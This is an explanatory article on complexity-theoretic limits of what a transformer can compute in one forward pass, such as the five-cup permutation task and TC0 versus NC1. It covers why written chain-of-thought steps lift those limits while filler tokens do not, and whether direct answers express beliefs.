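# Computational limits on a transformer's direct answer, and whether such an answer can be a belief

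## What happens when a language model answers without writing anything first?

A large language model is a program that continues text, one small piece at a time. Given a question, it can answer immediately, or it can first write out some working, which becomes part of its input, and then answer. Researchers call this working a chain of thought. A direct answer is one given without a chain of thought, and a reasoned answer is one that follows a chain of thought.

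A language model's direct answer often differs from the one it gives after writing out its reasoning, partly for mathematical reasons. The model computes a direct answer in a fixed number of sequential steps, however hard the question is. Complexity theory, the branch of computer science that classifies problems by the resources they need, gives strong reasons to think that some questions need more steps than that. The model will usually answer such a question anyway. Whether that answer can express a belief depends partly on what the model computes and partly on what a belief is.

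### Inside one forward pass

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the design stage by stage. Software first cuts the input into tokens, which are usually words or fragments of words. The input layer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, by adding a vector for the token to a vector for its position in the text. These vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which takes in and puts out one vector per token.

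A layer does two jobs. The first is attention, which moves information between positions. From the vector at position i the layer computes a "query" qᵢ, and from the vector at each position j it computes a "key" kⱼ and a "value" vⱼ. The match between query and key gives a score, sᵢⱼ = qᵢ·kⱼ / √d, where d is the length of the key. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one:

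αᵢⱼ = exp(sᵢⱼ) / Σₘ exp(sᵢₘ)

Position i receives the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. In models that generate text, the sum covers only position i and the positions before it. The layer also applies a feed-forward step, which transforms the vector at each position separately. A layer can process all positions at the same time, but the layers have to run in order because each one takes the output of the one below as its input.

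After the last layer, the model uses the vector at the final position to compute, for every token in the vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. One run of the input through all the model's layers, ending in these probabilities, is called a forward pass. Nothing in it is random, so the same input gives the same probabilities. A separate procedure then either takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to the probabilities, which is called sampling. To continue, the software appends the chosen token to the input and runs the model again.

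In some recent models, a pass goes through the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, describes two with published weights. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, for 44 layer applications per pass, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, for 192. Kahn (2026), in *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?*, reported that OpenAI uses this kind of looping in part of GPT-6 Astra, though Raschka found no official confirmation. Looping a fixed number of times raises the limit on what one pass can do but doesn't remove it, because the number of steps is still fixed.

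### More tokens in, more tokens out

A longer prompt gives the network more positions to process in parallel but no more layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, describe this as adding width without adding depth. The longer prompt doesn't change the serial depth, which is the number of computing steps that must come one after another because each needs the previous step's result.

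The number of sequential steps in a forward pass grows very slightly with the length of the text. Attention sums over all the positions it covers, and if a machine can add only two numbers at a time, a longer sum takes a few more rounds of adding. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates the effect for Google's Gemma 3 models by breaking a forward pass into elementary operations on one or two numbers. For the smallest model in the paper, the longest chain of dependent operations has at most 4,370 + 8·log₂T steps, where T is the number of tokens. Doubling the number of tokens therefore raises this bound by eight steps. At the model's maximum length the bound is 4,490 steps, of which 120 come from the length of the text.

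Serial depth does not vary greatly between models either. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) applied a similar measure to models with published weights. They found that serial depth closely follows the number of layers, with some exceptions, and has grown slowly in recent years. There is less evidence for closed models, but they quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

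Within one pass, information moves only upwards through the layers. A vector at layer 10 draws on vectors from layer 9, at its own position or earlier ones, and nothing the top layer computes can get back to the bottom. But once the software chooses a token and appends it to the input, that token enters the first layer of the next pass and carries a little of the previous result with it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore treat a generated text as one large circuit containing a copy of the whole network for every token written, with each copy taking in the prompt and the output of all earlier copies. In a 60-layer model, the first token of a direct answer is computed through 60 layers, while one that follows 500 tokens of reasoning can be the end of a path through 501 passes, or about 30,000 layers.

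### Five cups in a row

This difference matters in the following task. Five cups stand in a row in this order: red, blue, green, white, yellow. The prompt gives the starting order and a list of rearrangements, and the model must name the order of the cups after all the rearrangements are applied in sequence. A rearrangement can reshuffle the five places in any way, including leaving them alone, so there are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible rearrangements and 120 possible final orders. Each entry in the list is drawn at random from these 120 rearrangements, with equal probability.

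Suppose the list begins "swap the first and third cups; move the last cup to the front". The swap gives green, blue, red, white, yellow, and the move then gives yellow, green, blue, red, white. Moving first and then swapping gives blue, red, yellow, green, white. Because the order matters, counting how many times each rearrangement occurs is not enough to determine the answer. Following all but one entry doesn't help either, because each entry is drawn independently and with equal probability, so the missing one leaves 120 equally likely outcomes. The guessing baseline, which is the accuracy reached with no information about the particular question, is 1 in 120, or about 0.8 percent.

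Counting how often the word "river" occurs on a page can be done in parallel. One layer can simultaneously mark every position that holds the word, and a single attention step can average the marks over the page. Multiplying that average by the number of positions gives the count. A longer page requires no extra steps, at least if the model stores its numbers precisely enough.

He and colleagues compared the two kinds of work for eight inputs. Combining eight rearrangements one by one, as a person with pencil and paper would, takes seven steps in a row. It is quicker to merge neighbouring rearrangements in pairs, then merge the results in pairs, and so on, which takes three rounds. Where the answer depends only on counts, one very wide step is enough. With the pairwise method, a list of a thousand cup rearrangements needs only ten rounds, but the number of rounds still rises with the length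 of the list, while the number of layers does not. The theorems on transformers are about whether some cleverer shortcut could do the cups in a fixed number of steps.

### Getting a direct answer out of a model

The simplest way to get a direct answer is to ask for one, with an instruction such as "give only the final order". Models do not always follow this instruction, and one that reasons by default may write a chain of thought before the output that the user sees. Many models therefore have a setting that turns reasoning off. An experimenter can also start the answer by putting words like "The final order is" in the model's turn, so that the next token has to be a colour.

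Forced answering goes further by cutting off the model's chain of thought at some point and making it answer at once. He and colleagues did this with Qwen3 models on a task closely related to the cup task, in which the model has to name an object's final orientation, out of 60 possibilities, after a series of rotations. They let the model write up to a set number of reasoning tokens, from 0 to 2,048, closed the reasoning block, supplied the words "The final orientation is:", and blocked the token that would have reopened it. Only a limit of zero produces a direct answer, and answers given under higher limits should have a different name because they draw on partial working.

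In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) used forced answering on multiple-choice questions with options A to D. They converted the model's scores for the four letters into probabilities, which show both which option led and by how much.

These methods are no longer all available on the strongest models. According to Anthropic's documentation, trying to disable reasoning or supply the start of the answer on Claude Fable 5.2 returns an error, and the model determines when and how much to reason. *Adaptive thinking*, an Amazon Web Services documentation page, lists thirteen Claude models and names four, all from the Fable and Mythos lines, on which users cannot turn reasoning off. Outsiders can only instruct these models not to reason, and the models may not comply. Experiments are much cleaner on open-weight models, which researchers can run on their own machines and control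 token by token. Boppana and colleagues and He and colleagues both used open-weight models.

Even a clean direct answer usually takes more than one pass. "Blue, green, yellow, red, white" is at least five tokens, so the model produces the last colour on the fifth pass or later, with the earlier colours already in its input. An answer of many tokens therefore involves some serial work. For He and colleagues, this doesn't affect the theory as long as the answer has a fixed length, because the number of passes is then fixed too. If the answer grows with the question, its tokens count as part of the chain. A model writing an essay "without reasoning" may therefore have plenty of room to reason as it writes. An experimenter who wants exactly one pass can give each of the 120 orders a single-token label and ask for the label.

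A wrong direct answer also does not show that the question was too deep for one pass. In one test by He and colleagues, Qwen3-32B had to count marked items in a text. They let the model finish its reasoning, replaced every reasoning token with the same neutral token, and forced an answer. This lowered accuracy from 99 to 97 percent on the shortest texts and from 97 to 17 percent on the longest. They had expected almost no loss, since counting is parallel work that a shallow computation can do. A model may not have learned the one-pass method, or may have learned to count only by writing its way through the text.

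### Belief, credence and guess

In philosophy, credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition, between 0 and 1. Outright belief is taking a proposition to be true, rather than giving it some credence. A guess is, roughly, an answer that someone gives to a question without taking it to be true, though philosophers have refined this definition in competing ways. In the study of neural networks, a probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read information from a model's internal activations, the vectors that its layers compute.

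A person who works through the list of rearrangements on paper and answers "blue, green, yellow, red, white" believes that the cups are in that order. Someone who must answer after two seconds with the list may guess the same order. We can usually ask people whether they were guessing. A language model's words are even less help in telling a belief from a guess, because of how sampling works. If a forward pass ends with a probability of 0.95 on one order, the sampling procedure will most likely print that order, but if the pass ends with a probability of 1/120 on every order, the procedure will still print one of them, without any sign of uncertainty.

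Checking the model's probabilities, or using a probe on its activations, separates those two cases but does not yet show which of them involve belief. When a probe can predict a model's final answer from its activations partway through the reasoning, Boppana and colleagues call that answer the model's internal belief. The label is convenient, but a probe can recover a guess in the same way if the model's output is already fixed.

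A direct answer is harder to interpret when the list of rearrangements is too long for the model to work through in a single pass. The model may name one order of the cups when asked to answer directly and a different order when allowed to reason first. An experimenter comparing the two may report that the model changed its mind, or that it believes one thing and says another. Either report would be correct only if the direct answer expressed a belief, and it may not have if the model could not have worked the answer out in one pass.

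## What has been proved about the limits of a single pass?

A single forward pass can do no more than a certain kind of shallow circuit. Following a long list of cup rearrangements is beyond those circuits if and only if two classes of problems, TC0 and NC1, are different. Most complexity theorists think they are different, but the question is still open, and nobody has proved that a single pass cannot do the cup task. Some other limits don't depend on any conjecture, but they apply to weaker models or to other tasks.

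### Circuits with few levels

Complexity theorists often study parallel computation with circuits. A circuit is a set of gates wired together without loops. Each gate takes some bits (zeros and ones) and outputs one bit. The size of a circuit is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Depth corresponds to serial depth, because a gate has to wait for the gates that feed it. Each circuit handles inputs of only one length, so a method for solving a problem is a family of circuits, one for each input length n. A family has polynomial size if the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

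AC0 is the class of problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate can take any number of inputs. Searching a page for the word "river" is in AC0. A few gates at each position check for the word, all at the same time, and one OR gate takes all the results and outputs true if the page contains the word.

TC0 also allows threshold gates, which output 1 when at least k of their inputs are 1, for some chosen k, and so can count. A single threshold gate can solve majority, the problem of deciding whether more than half of the bits in a string are 1. No AC0 family can solve majority, which is the standard proof that AC0 and TC0 differ. *Hardness of "Infinite Energy" Puzzles* (2026) uses this result to show that counting is the only difficulty in a certain puzzle.

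In NC1, a gate can take only two inputs, but the depth can grow in proportion to the logarithm of n, so doubling the input adds a fixed number of levels. A tree of small adders can replace a wide threshold gate within that depth, so NC1 contains everything in TC0. It also contains the cup task, because merging two rearrangements takes a fixed number of gates and the pairwise method needs about log₂ n rounds.

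### Why a forward pass fits inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2023) that TC0 circuits can compute anything a transformer can compute in one pass, if the transformer has a fixed number of layers and stores its numbers with logarithmic precision. Logarithmic precision means that each number takes up c·log₂ n bits for an input of n tokens, where c is a constant. The proof replaces each part of the transformer with a few levels of gates.

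The first part is everything that happens at a single position, such as the feed-forward step. A vector has a fixed number of entries, so it takes up k·log₂ n bits for some constant k, and there are 2^(k·log₂ n) = nᵏ possible vectors. Since nᵏ is polynomial, the circuit can include a complete lookup table, with one AND gate to recognise each possible vector and one OR gate for each bit of the output. This takes about three levels of gates, however complicated the function the network has learned.

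An attention score sᵢⱼ depends on the vectors at only two positions, so a larger table, with n²ᵏ rows, can list the score for every possible pair of vectors. There are at most n² pairs of positions, and the circuit can compute all their scores at once.

Next, softmax has to add up as many as n numbers, and for this the circuit needs threshold gates. A lookup table would need a row for every combination of n numbers, and there are exponentially many. In the simplest case, with positive whole numbers, a number of c·log₂ n bits is never larger than nᶜ, so a table can convert it into a tally of at most nᶜ marks. Adding the n numbers then means counting the marks in all the tallies, which a single level of threshold gates can do. Negative numbers, fractions and rounding add detail but don't change the outcome.

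Softmax then divides each exponential by the sum. Both numbers are short, so the circuit can look up the result in another table. It also uses a table to multiply each value by its weight, and it adds up the weighted values by the same counting method as before.

Each layer of the transformer therefore becomes a fixed number of levels of gates. If that number is 20, a 60-layer transformer becomes a circuit with 1,200 levels, plus a few for the input and output. The circuit gets wider as the text gets longer, but it doesn't get deeper.

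The argument fails without the assumption of fixed depth. If the number of layers could grow with log n, the circuit's depth would grow too, and the model would have enough layers to combine the cup rearrangements in pairs.

The restriction to polynomial size matters because a circuit of unlimited size could contain a lookup table with a row for every possible text of n tokens, and so could solve any problem in three levels. A transformer always meets this restriction, since it has n positions and its attention compares at most n² pairs of them.

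Logarithmic precision keeps the lookup tables small and describes real models reasonably well. A count up to one million needs about 20 bits, and models store and add numbers in formats of roughly that size. Chiang (2024), in *Transformers in Uniform TC0*, proved that the bound still holds if the number of bits grows polynomially with n, so more precise arithmetic would not let a transformer solve problems outside TC0.

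The bound is tighter when the model's numbers are less precise. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* that a transformer whose numbers have a fixed number of bits, however long the input, can only solve problems in AC0 in one pass. Suppose the model counts marked positions by adding one for each and rounding after each addition. The total soon gets so large that adding another one does not change it, so the model cannot tell a hundred thousand marks from a million. It can only distinguish totals up to some fixed number, and AND and OR gates are enough for that. For example, a circuit can check for at least two marks with an AND gate for every pair of positions and an OR gate that combines their outputs.

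The type of attention matters for the same reason. According to *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* (2026), Hao, Angluin and Frank placed transformers with hard attention, in which each position reads from only one other position, in AC0. The later bound for saturated attention, which averages over all positions tied for the highest score, is TC0. A transformer can count because it can average over many positions, as in the example of counting the word "river".

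### What the bound does not exclude

TC0 contains several problems that seem to need many sequential steps. One is parity, deciding whether a string of bits has an odd number of ones. The obvious method is to go along the string and flip a switch whenever a bit is 1. A threshold circuit can instead have a gate for each k from 1 to n, the length of the string, that checks whether there are at least k ones. The next level checks, for each odd k, whether there are exactly k ones, meaning at least k but not at least k + 1. If any of these checks succeeds, the number of ones is odd.

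The circuit sorts in a similar way, by comparing every pair of items at once and counting, for each item, how many others are smaller. That count gives the item's place in the sorted list. Long multiplication is also in TC0, because it consists of adding shifted copies of one number, and threshold circuits can add many long numbers in a fixed number of levels.

Division took researchers longer. The method replaces each number with its remainders after division by many small primes, which breaks a product of many large numbers into small calculations that can run in parallel. Hesse completed the proof in 2001 by showing that a simple rule can generate the circuits for every input length.

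So if a model gives the wrong product of two 20-digit numbers when it answers directly, the TC0 bound doesn't explain the error. But a given transformer may still be unable to solve a problem in TC0. The theorem only sets an upper limit on what transformers can compute, and the circuit for a problem may be much larger than the model. The model may also not have learned the method, which could explain why Qwen3-32B has trouble counting.

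### Barrington's theorem and the five cups

The cup task is a word problem, which asks for the single result of many operations applied in order. The operations form a group, meaning that any two in a row are equivalent to a single operation in the set, and each can be undone by one in the set. The 120 rearrangements of five cups form the group S5, and the 60 that are equivalent to an even number of swaps form a smaller group, A5. The 60 rotations of a regular dodecahedron combine in the same way as the members of A5, so a task about turning one is the same problem in another form.

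Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem of A5 is complete for NC1, meaning that it is in NC1 and that a very simple translation turns every other problem in NC1 into it. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) cites the result for all rearrangements of five objects. The result was surprising because tracking the order of five objects takes only seven bits of memory, while an NC1 circuit can have thousands of intermediate results.

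The proof converts a circuit into a list of instructions for moving cups. Each instruction reads one input bit and applies one rearrangement if the bit is 1 and another if it is 0. The goal is to build a list for each gate that moves the cups in a cycle through all five places if the gate outputs 1 and leaves every cup where it was if the gate outputs 0.

An input bit needs only one instruction. The list for a NOT gate is the list for the gate's input, followed by the reverse of that list's cycle. If the input is 1, the cycle and its reverse cancel out. If the input is 0, only the reverse remains, which is also a cycle through all five places. The extra move can be combined with the last instruction, so the list stays the same length.

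An AND gate has two inputs, a and b. Let the list for a produce cycle σ when a is 1, and let the list for b produce cycle τ when b is 1. The list for the AND gate does the following:

1. Run the list for a.
2. Run the list for b.
3. Undo the list for a.
4. Undo the list for b.

If a is 0, the first and third steps do nothing, so the second and fourth cancel out. If b is 0, the second and fourth do nothing, so the first and third cancel out. If both are 1, the cups go through σ, τ, the reverse of σ and the reverse of τ, which don't cancel if the cycles are chosen correctly. For example, if σ moves the cups around the places in the order 1→2→3→4→5→1 and τ moves them 1→3→5→4→2→1, the four steps together move them 1→3→2→5→4→1. This is again a cycle through all five places, and renumbering the places can turn it into any other such cycle, so the list can be an input to the next gate. An OR gate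 can be made from AND and NOT.

Each level of the circuit makes the list at most four times as long, so a circuit of depth d needs at most 4ᵈ instructions. If d is c·log₂ n, this is n²ᶜ, a polynomial in n. Anything that could solve the cup task on long lists in a fixed number of levels could therefore also solve every problem in NC1 in a fixed number of levels. So if the cup task is in TC0, then TC0 and NC1 are the same class. The converse holds because the cup task is in NC1.

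The construction fails with four cups, because nesting the steps of doing and undoing deeply enough leaves every cup in place. The word problem for four cups is in TC0.

Together with Merrill and Sabharwal's theorem, this implies that if TC0 and NC1 are different, no transformer with a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision can solve the cup task in one pass for lists of every length. Each such transformer would then get at least one list wrong at some length. The theorem doesn't give that length or the share of lists the model would get wrong.

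### Problems that rest on weaker assumptions

Other tasks would remain out of reach even if TC0 and NC1 turned out to be the same. NC1 is contained in the larger classes L, NL, P and PSPACE, each of which contains the ones before it. L has the problems that a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n. NL is a version of L in which the computer can also make guesses and check them. P has the problems solvable in polynomial time, and PSPACE has those solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. The table gives a complete problem for each class and what would have to be true for a single pass to be unable to solve it.

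| Task | Complete for | Beyond a single pass if |
|---|---|---|
| Find the order of five cups after a list of rearrangements | NC1 | TC0 ≠ NC1 |
| Decide whether a network contains a path between two points | L | TC0 ≠ L |
| Do the same when the links are one-way | NL | TC0 ≠ NL |
| Find the output of a given circuit on a given input | P | TC0 ≠ P |
| Decide whether a logical formula with "for every" and "there is" is true | PSPACE | no condition needed |

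The assumptions get weaker down the table. A proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would establish the limits in every row, while a proof that they are the same would affect only the first. Circuit evaluation is therefore a safer example than the cup task of a question beyond one pass. The cup task is easier to use in experiments because its answers are short and evenly spread.

Connectivity can also make one of two similar-looking questions much harder than the other. *Seeing vs. Counting* (2026) tests multimodal models on pairs of such image tasks. One task is to compute the Euler characteristic of a black-and-white image, which is the number of separate regions minus the number of holes. Counting small patterns of neighbouring pixels is enough to compute it, so the task is in TC0. Counting the regions alone is at least as hard as anything in NC1, because it depends on which pixels connect across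 the whole image.

The last row does not depend on a conjecture, because Merrill and Sabharwal's circuits are simple enough for a machine with logarithmic memory to construct and run. A single pass therefore cannot solve anything outside L, and the space hierarchy theorem of 1965 implies that L is smaller than PSPACE. This doesn't help much in comparing direct answers with reasoned ones, since a chain of thought of practical length probably cannot solve these problems either.

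### Is the question about TC0 and NC1 still open?

AI systems settled so many problems in complexity theory in autumn 2026 that older statements about what is open may be out of date. *Open No More* (2026), by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in Computational Complexity, reports that OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 372 open problems in October. Fortnow's index of the manuscripts, *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science. These include a proof that randomness gives no extra power to machines with logarithmic memory, but none concerns TC0 and NC1.

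In November, Anthropic and OpenAI each proved that VP and VNP, two classes concerning circuits that add and multiply numbers, are different. Whether they differ had been a central question since the 1970s. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) explains why the result does not carry over to circuits that work on bits, which could be much more powerful. Even the equivalent result for bits would show only that some very hard counting problems cannot be solved by circuits of depth (log n)². TC0 and NC1 both lie below that level, so they could still be the same.

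More results followed within a day. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, described OpenAI's new lower bounds for matrix multiplication and the Fourier transform, which are again about arithmetic. *Seeing vs. Counting*, also from November, reports that TC0 is conjectured, but not proved, to be strictly smaller than the class of problems solvable with logarithmic memory. NC1 lies between those two classes, so a proof that TC0 and NC1 differ would also have proved that conjecture. Whether TC0 and NC1 differ therefore seems to have been an open question at the end of November 2026.

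A small improvement to a known lower bound would prove that TC0 and NC1 are different. Researchers know that threshold circuits of depth d need at least n^(1+1/cᵈ) wires for certain NC1-complete problems, where c is about 2.41. That is only slightly more than n. *Bootstrapping Results for Threshold Circuits "Just Beyond" Known Lower Bounds* (Chen and Tell, 2019) showed that proving the same bound for every c greater than 1 would be enough to separate the two classes. Because the consequence would be so large, the improvement may be harder to prove than it looks.

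Bounds on unrestricted circuits are weak too. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best known lower bound for any function computable in polynomial time is about 3.5n gates. Experts disagree about how soon the larger questions will be settled. In late November, Fortnow called P versus NP "far out of reach for man or machine", while Aaronson wrote a day later that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

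The main reason to expect that TC0 and NC1 differ is that nobody has found a fixed-depth method for any NC1-complete problem in decades of trying. Such evidence now deserves slightly less weight, because the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard conjecture about how long it takes to solve certain logic problems, had similar support until OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it in 2026. In *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reported lowering a personal estimate of the probability that P ≠ NP from 97 to 95 percent in response, and raising it to 96 after the result on VP and VNP. A fixed-depth method for the cup task would be more surprising than a somewhat faster algorithm, but it remains possible.

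### Limits that need no conjecture

Parity is the best-known example of a proved limit. In the early 1980s, Furst, Saxe and Sipser, and independently Ajtai, proved that no AC0 circuit family can compute it. A common way to prove this is to fix most of the input bits at random. A wide OR gate outputs 1 if any of its inputs is 1, so most wide gates at the bottom of the circuit then have a settled output or depend on only a few of the remaining bits. The circuit can then be rearranged to have one fewer level. Repeating this a few times leaves a circuit so small that it ignores some of the unfixed bits. But parity depends on every unfixed bit, because changing any one of them changes the answer. The original circuit must therefore be wrong on some input, unless it is exponentially large.

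Suppose every entry in the list either swaps the first two cups or leaves all the cups in place. The final order then shows whether the number of swaps was odd or even, so any method that solves the cup task can also compute parity. A fixed-depth transformer with constant precision cannot compute parity at every length, so it cannot solve the cup task at every length either, whether or not TC0 and NC1 are the same. This argument does not apply to a transformer with logarithmic precision, because parity is in TC0.

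Recent progress on AC0 has not closed this gap. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026) describes how OpenAI improved a bound on three-level circuits that had not been improved in four decades, and how Chukhin then extended the improvement to every fixed depth. These circuits have no threshold gates, so the new bounds don't apply to a transformer that can count.

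In *Theoretical Limitations of Multi-Layer Transformer* (2024), Chen, Peng and Wu instead proved a limit directly for transformers with several layers. The model's task is to apply a series of functions, each given in the prompt as a table. For instance, one table might list each student's teacher, another each teacher's home town, and a third the river that runs through each town. To find the river for a given student, the model has to look up the teacher, then the town, then the river, because each lookup depends on the result of the one before.

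The proof models the positions in the text as parties that exchange messages, with one round per layer. Each party can do unlimited calculation alone but can send only a limited number of bits, and it receives messages only from earlier positions. The proof relies on how much information can move in each round and assumes nothing about which circuits can solve which problems, so it needs no conjecture about TC0.

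They showed that a transformer with k layers can apply k such functions in sequence only if the amount of information it handles at each position grows as some power of n. With one more layer, a far smaller model is enough. This limit on depth is weak for large models, because the exponent shrinks so quickly as k rises that with dozens of layers the bound excludes nothing at any realistic input length. The bound also depends on tables that get larger as the input grows, so it does not apply to the cups, where each rearrangement is a table with only five entries.

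## Why do written steps lift the limit when blank ones do not?

A written token carries a result from the end of one forward pass to the start of the next. A blank token, such as a dot, gives the model one more position to compute on but carries no result, so the model still has to get from the question to the answer in the same number of layers.

### One rearrangement per step

Suppose the cups start as red, blue, green, white, yellow, and the list again begins "swap the first and third cups; move the last cup to the front". Before answering, the model writes the order after the first entry: green, blue, red, white, yellow. It then needs two lookups to write the first colour of the next order. One attention step finds the second entry, which moves the last cup to the front. Another finds the fifth colour in the order just written, yellow, and copies it. Each of the other four colours also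 takes two such lookups.

The model also has to keep its place in the list, which it can do by counting the orders already written in parallel. So each pass has the same small task after 900 entries as after two, and a few layers are enough for it. A list of a thousand entries takes about 5,000 colour tokens, and the last five are the answer.

Li and colleagues, who proved the AC0 bound for transformers with constant precision, describe this as resetting the depth of a result to zero, since the next pass reads the result in at the first layer. Each token carries very little information, at most 17 bits with a vocabulary of 129,000 tokens. That is enough for the cup task because the order of five cups takes only seven bits.

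### What a longer chain adds

The theorems classify chains by how their length grows with the length of the input, n.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a fixed-depth transformer can then solve |
|---|---|
| c·log₂ n, for a constant c | Nothing outside TC0 |
| Proportional to n | The cup task, among others |
| Proportional to n² | Whether a network of one-way links contains a path between two points |
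| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems in P |

Li and colleagues proved the result in the first row, for numbers with logarithmic precision and a fixed decimal point, by replacing the chain with a circuit that tests every possible chain at once. A model that always picks the most likely token writes only one chain for each question. If the vocabulary has V tokens and the chain has T, there are Vᵀ possible chains. When T is c·log₂ n, that is n^(c·log₂ V), which is polynomial in n, so the circuit can have a separate branch for each one. Each branch checks in parallel whether the model would have written each of its tokens after the ones before it. Only one branch passes every check, and the circuit outputs that branch's answer. This circuit is much wider than the original model's but hardly any deeper.

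This result is about how the circuit grows, and short chains can still be useful in practice. For a ten-token chain and a vocabulary of 129,000, the circuit would need about 10⁵¹ branches. A few dozen written tokens may well let a real model follow a short list that it would get wrong in one pass.

The other rows come from *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023). With a chain whose length is proportional to n, a transformer can imitate any machine that has a fixed number of states and reads its input one symbol at a time. The cup task needs such a machine with 120 states, one for each order. So if TC0 and NC1 differ, a chain of this length lets a transformer do something it cannot do in one pass.

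Chains of polynomial length can solve only problems in P, because an ordinary computer can run polynomially many forward passes in polynomial time. To show that such chains can solve every problem in P, Merrill and Sabharwal had a transformer imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which moves along a tape and changes one symbol at a time. Each written token records the machine's new state, the symbol it wrote and the direction it moved. To find the symbol at the machine's current place on the tape, the transformer adds up the recorded moves and then looks for the last step at which the machine was there. Li and colleagues used circuits instead, writing one token for the output of each gate, so that the number of gates matters but the depth of the circuit does not.

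Both constructions show that suitable weights exist, in slightly idealised transformers. They don't show that training would find those weights.

*A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* proves, without relying on a conjecture, that longer chains can solve more problems, provided the chains are at least linear in the input length n. For instance, some problem can be solved with about n^1.01 steps but not with a number proportional to n. The proof depends on a classical theorem about total computing time, so the extra power could come from doing more computation rather than from doing it in sequence.

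Li and colleagues also tested the theory on small transformers trained from scratch. One task was to combine rearrangements of five objects. Without a chain, accuracy was mostly about 20 percent, the rate expected from guessing one object out of five. Models that wrote the partial results did well even with few layers, although a chain counted as correct only if every token in it was right.

A chain also gives a model more to learn from during training, which could explain the difference without depth. To test this, the researchers trained other models to predict the same partial results at each position of the input, without feeding them back in. These models got the extra training signal without the extra passes, and they did poorly on the task. On addition modulo 7, which can be done in parallel, shallow models trained this way did well up to moderate lengths. The theory predicts this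 pattern, though a small model's failure to learn a task is weaker evidence than a proof that it cannot do it.

### Could the chain be much shorter?

Long chains take a lot of time and computation, so it matters whether a model could skip most of the steps. Amiri, Huang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* that for many tasks it cannot, at least if each attention calculation reads from only one position.

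Suppose a model computes the parity of n bits correctly after writing a chain much shorter than n. The proof fixes some of the bits so that they capture most of the attention. Every vector computed from the input then depends on only a few of the remaining bits, and this number doesn't grow with n. Each token of the chain therefore depends on only a limited number of free bits, and fixing those bits for every token determines the whole chain and the answer. Because the chain is short, some bits are still free, so the model must be wrong on some input, as in the proof for AC0 circuits.

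The argument extends to every task that a machine with a fixed number of states can do. A hard-attention transformer needs no chain if the task is in AC0, and otherwise needs one that grows in proportion to the length of the input. The cup task includes parity as a special case, so it is not in AC0. For these transformers, a chain proportional to the length of the list is therefore both necessary and sufficient, whether or not TC0 equals NC1.

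Transformers that can average over many positions may need shorter chains. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) showed only that the chains of such transformers must grow faster than log n on tasks like the cups, assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. Parity is in TC0, so in principle such a transformer might need no chain for it.

Trained models seem to stay closer to the stricter bound. When Amiri and colleagues trained transformers on strings of up to 500 bits and had them write the running parity only after every k-th bit, the models succeeded only up to about k = 3. A model can evidently do a few steps per pass, which shortens the chain by a constant factor. The bounds apply to the hardest inputs of each length, so an average input might need fewer steps.

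### Why dots add width and not depth

Filler tokens are tokens without relevant content, such as a row of dots, placed before the answer. They don't depend on anything the model computes, so the software can add them all to the prompt and process everything in one pass. The vectors at the dots can use information from the question, and the answer can use information from those vectors, but lengthening the prompt, with dots or anything else, adds no layers.

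The same is true if the model produces the dots itself, one pass at a time. Whatever each pass has computed, the next token to enter the first layer is a dot. (If the model could decide when to stop, the number of dots would carry a little information.)

In the cup task, dots give the model more room for merging neighbouring rearrangements, but they don't reduce the number of rounds.

*Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proves that a fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many filler tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. It cannot solve more because extra positions widen the equivalent circuit without deepening it. Without filler, it may well solve fewer. One layer of attention compares pairs of positions, but a problem in TC0 might require checking every group of three. With n³ filler tokens, each group can have its own position.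 *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) shows that the result holds for several types of attention and for both narrow and wide models, as long as the precision grows with the input. With constant precision, the transformer can solve exactly the problems in AC0.

Filler is also a poor substitute for written steps under hard attention. Amiri and colleagues proved that to compute the parity of n bits, the number of dots would have to grow faster than any polynomial in n, whereas a chain of written results needs only about n tokens.

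### From toy models to Claude Opus 4.5

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) gave the first clear demonstration that filler can help, using a problem that needs width, meaning many computations in parallel. A four-layer transformer was given a list of items, each a few digits long, and had to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. A filler position can add up one pair, and the next layer can look for a third item that completes it. On lists of twelve items, the transformer was 100 percent accurate with filler and 66 percent accurate without it, which was close to guessing.

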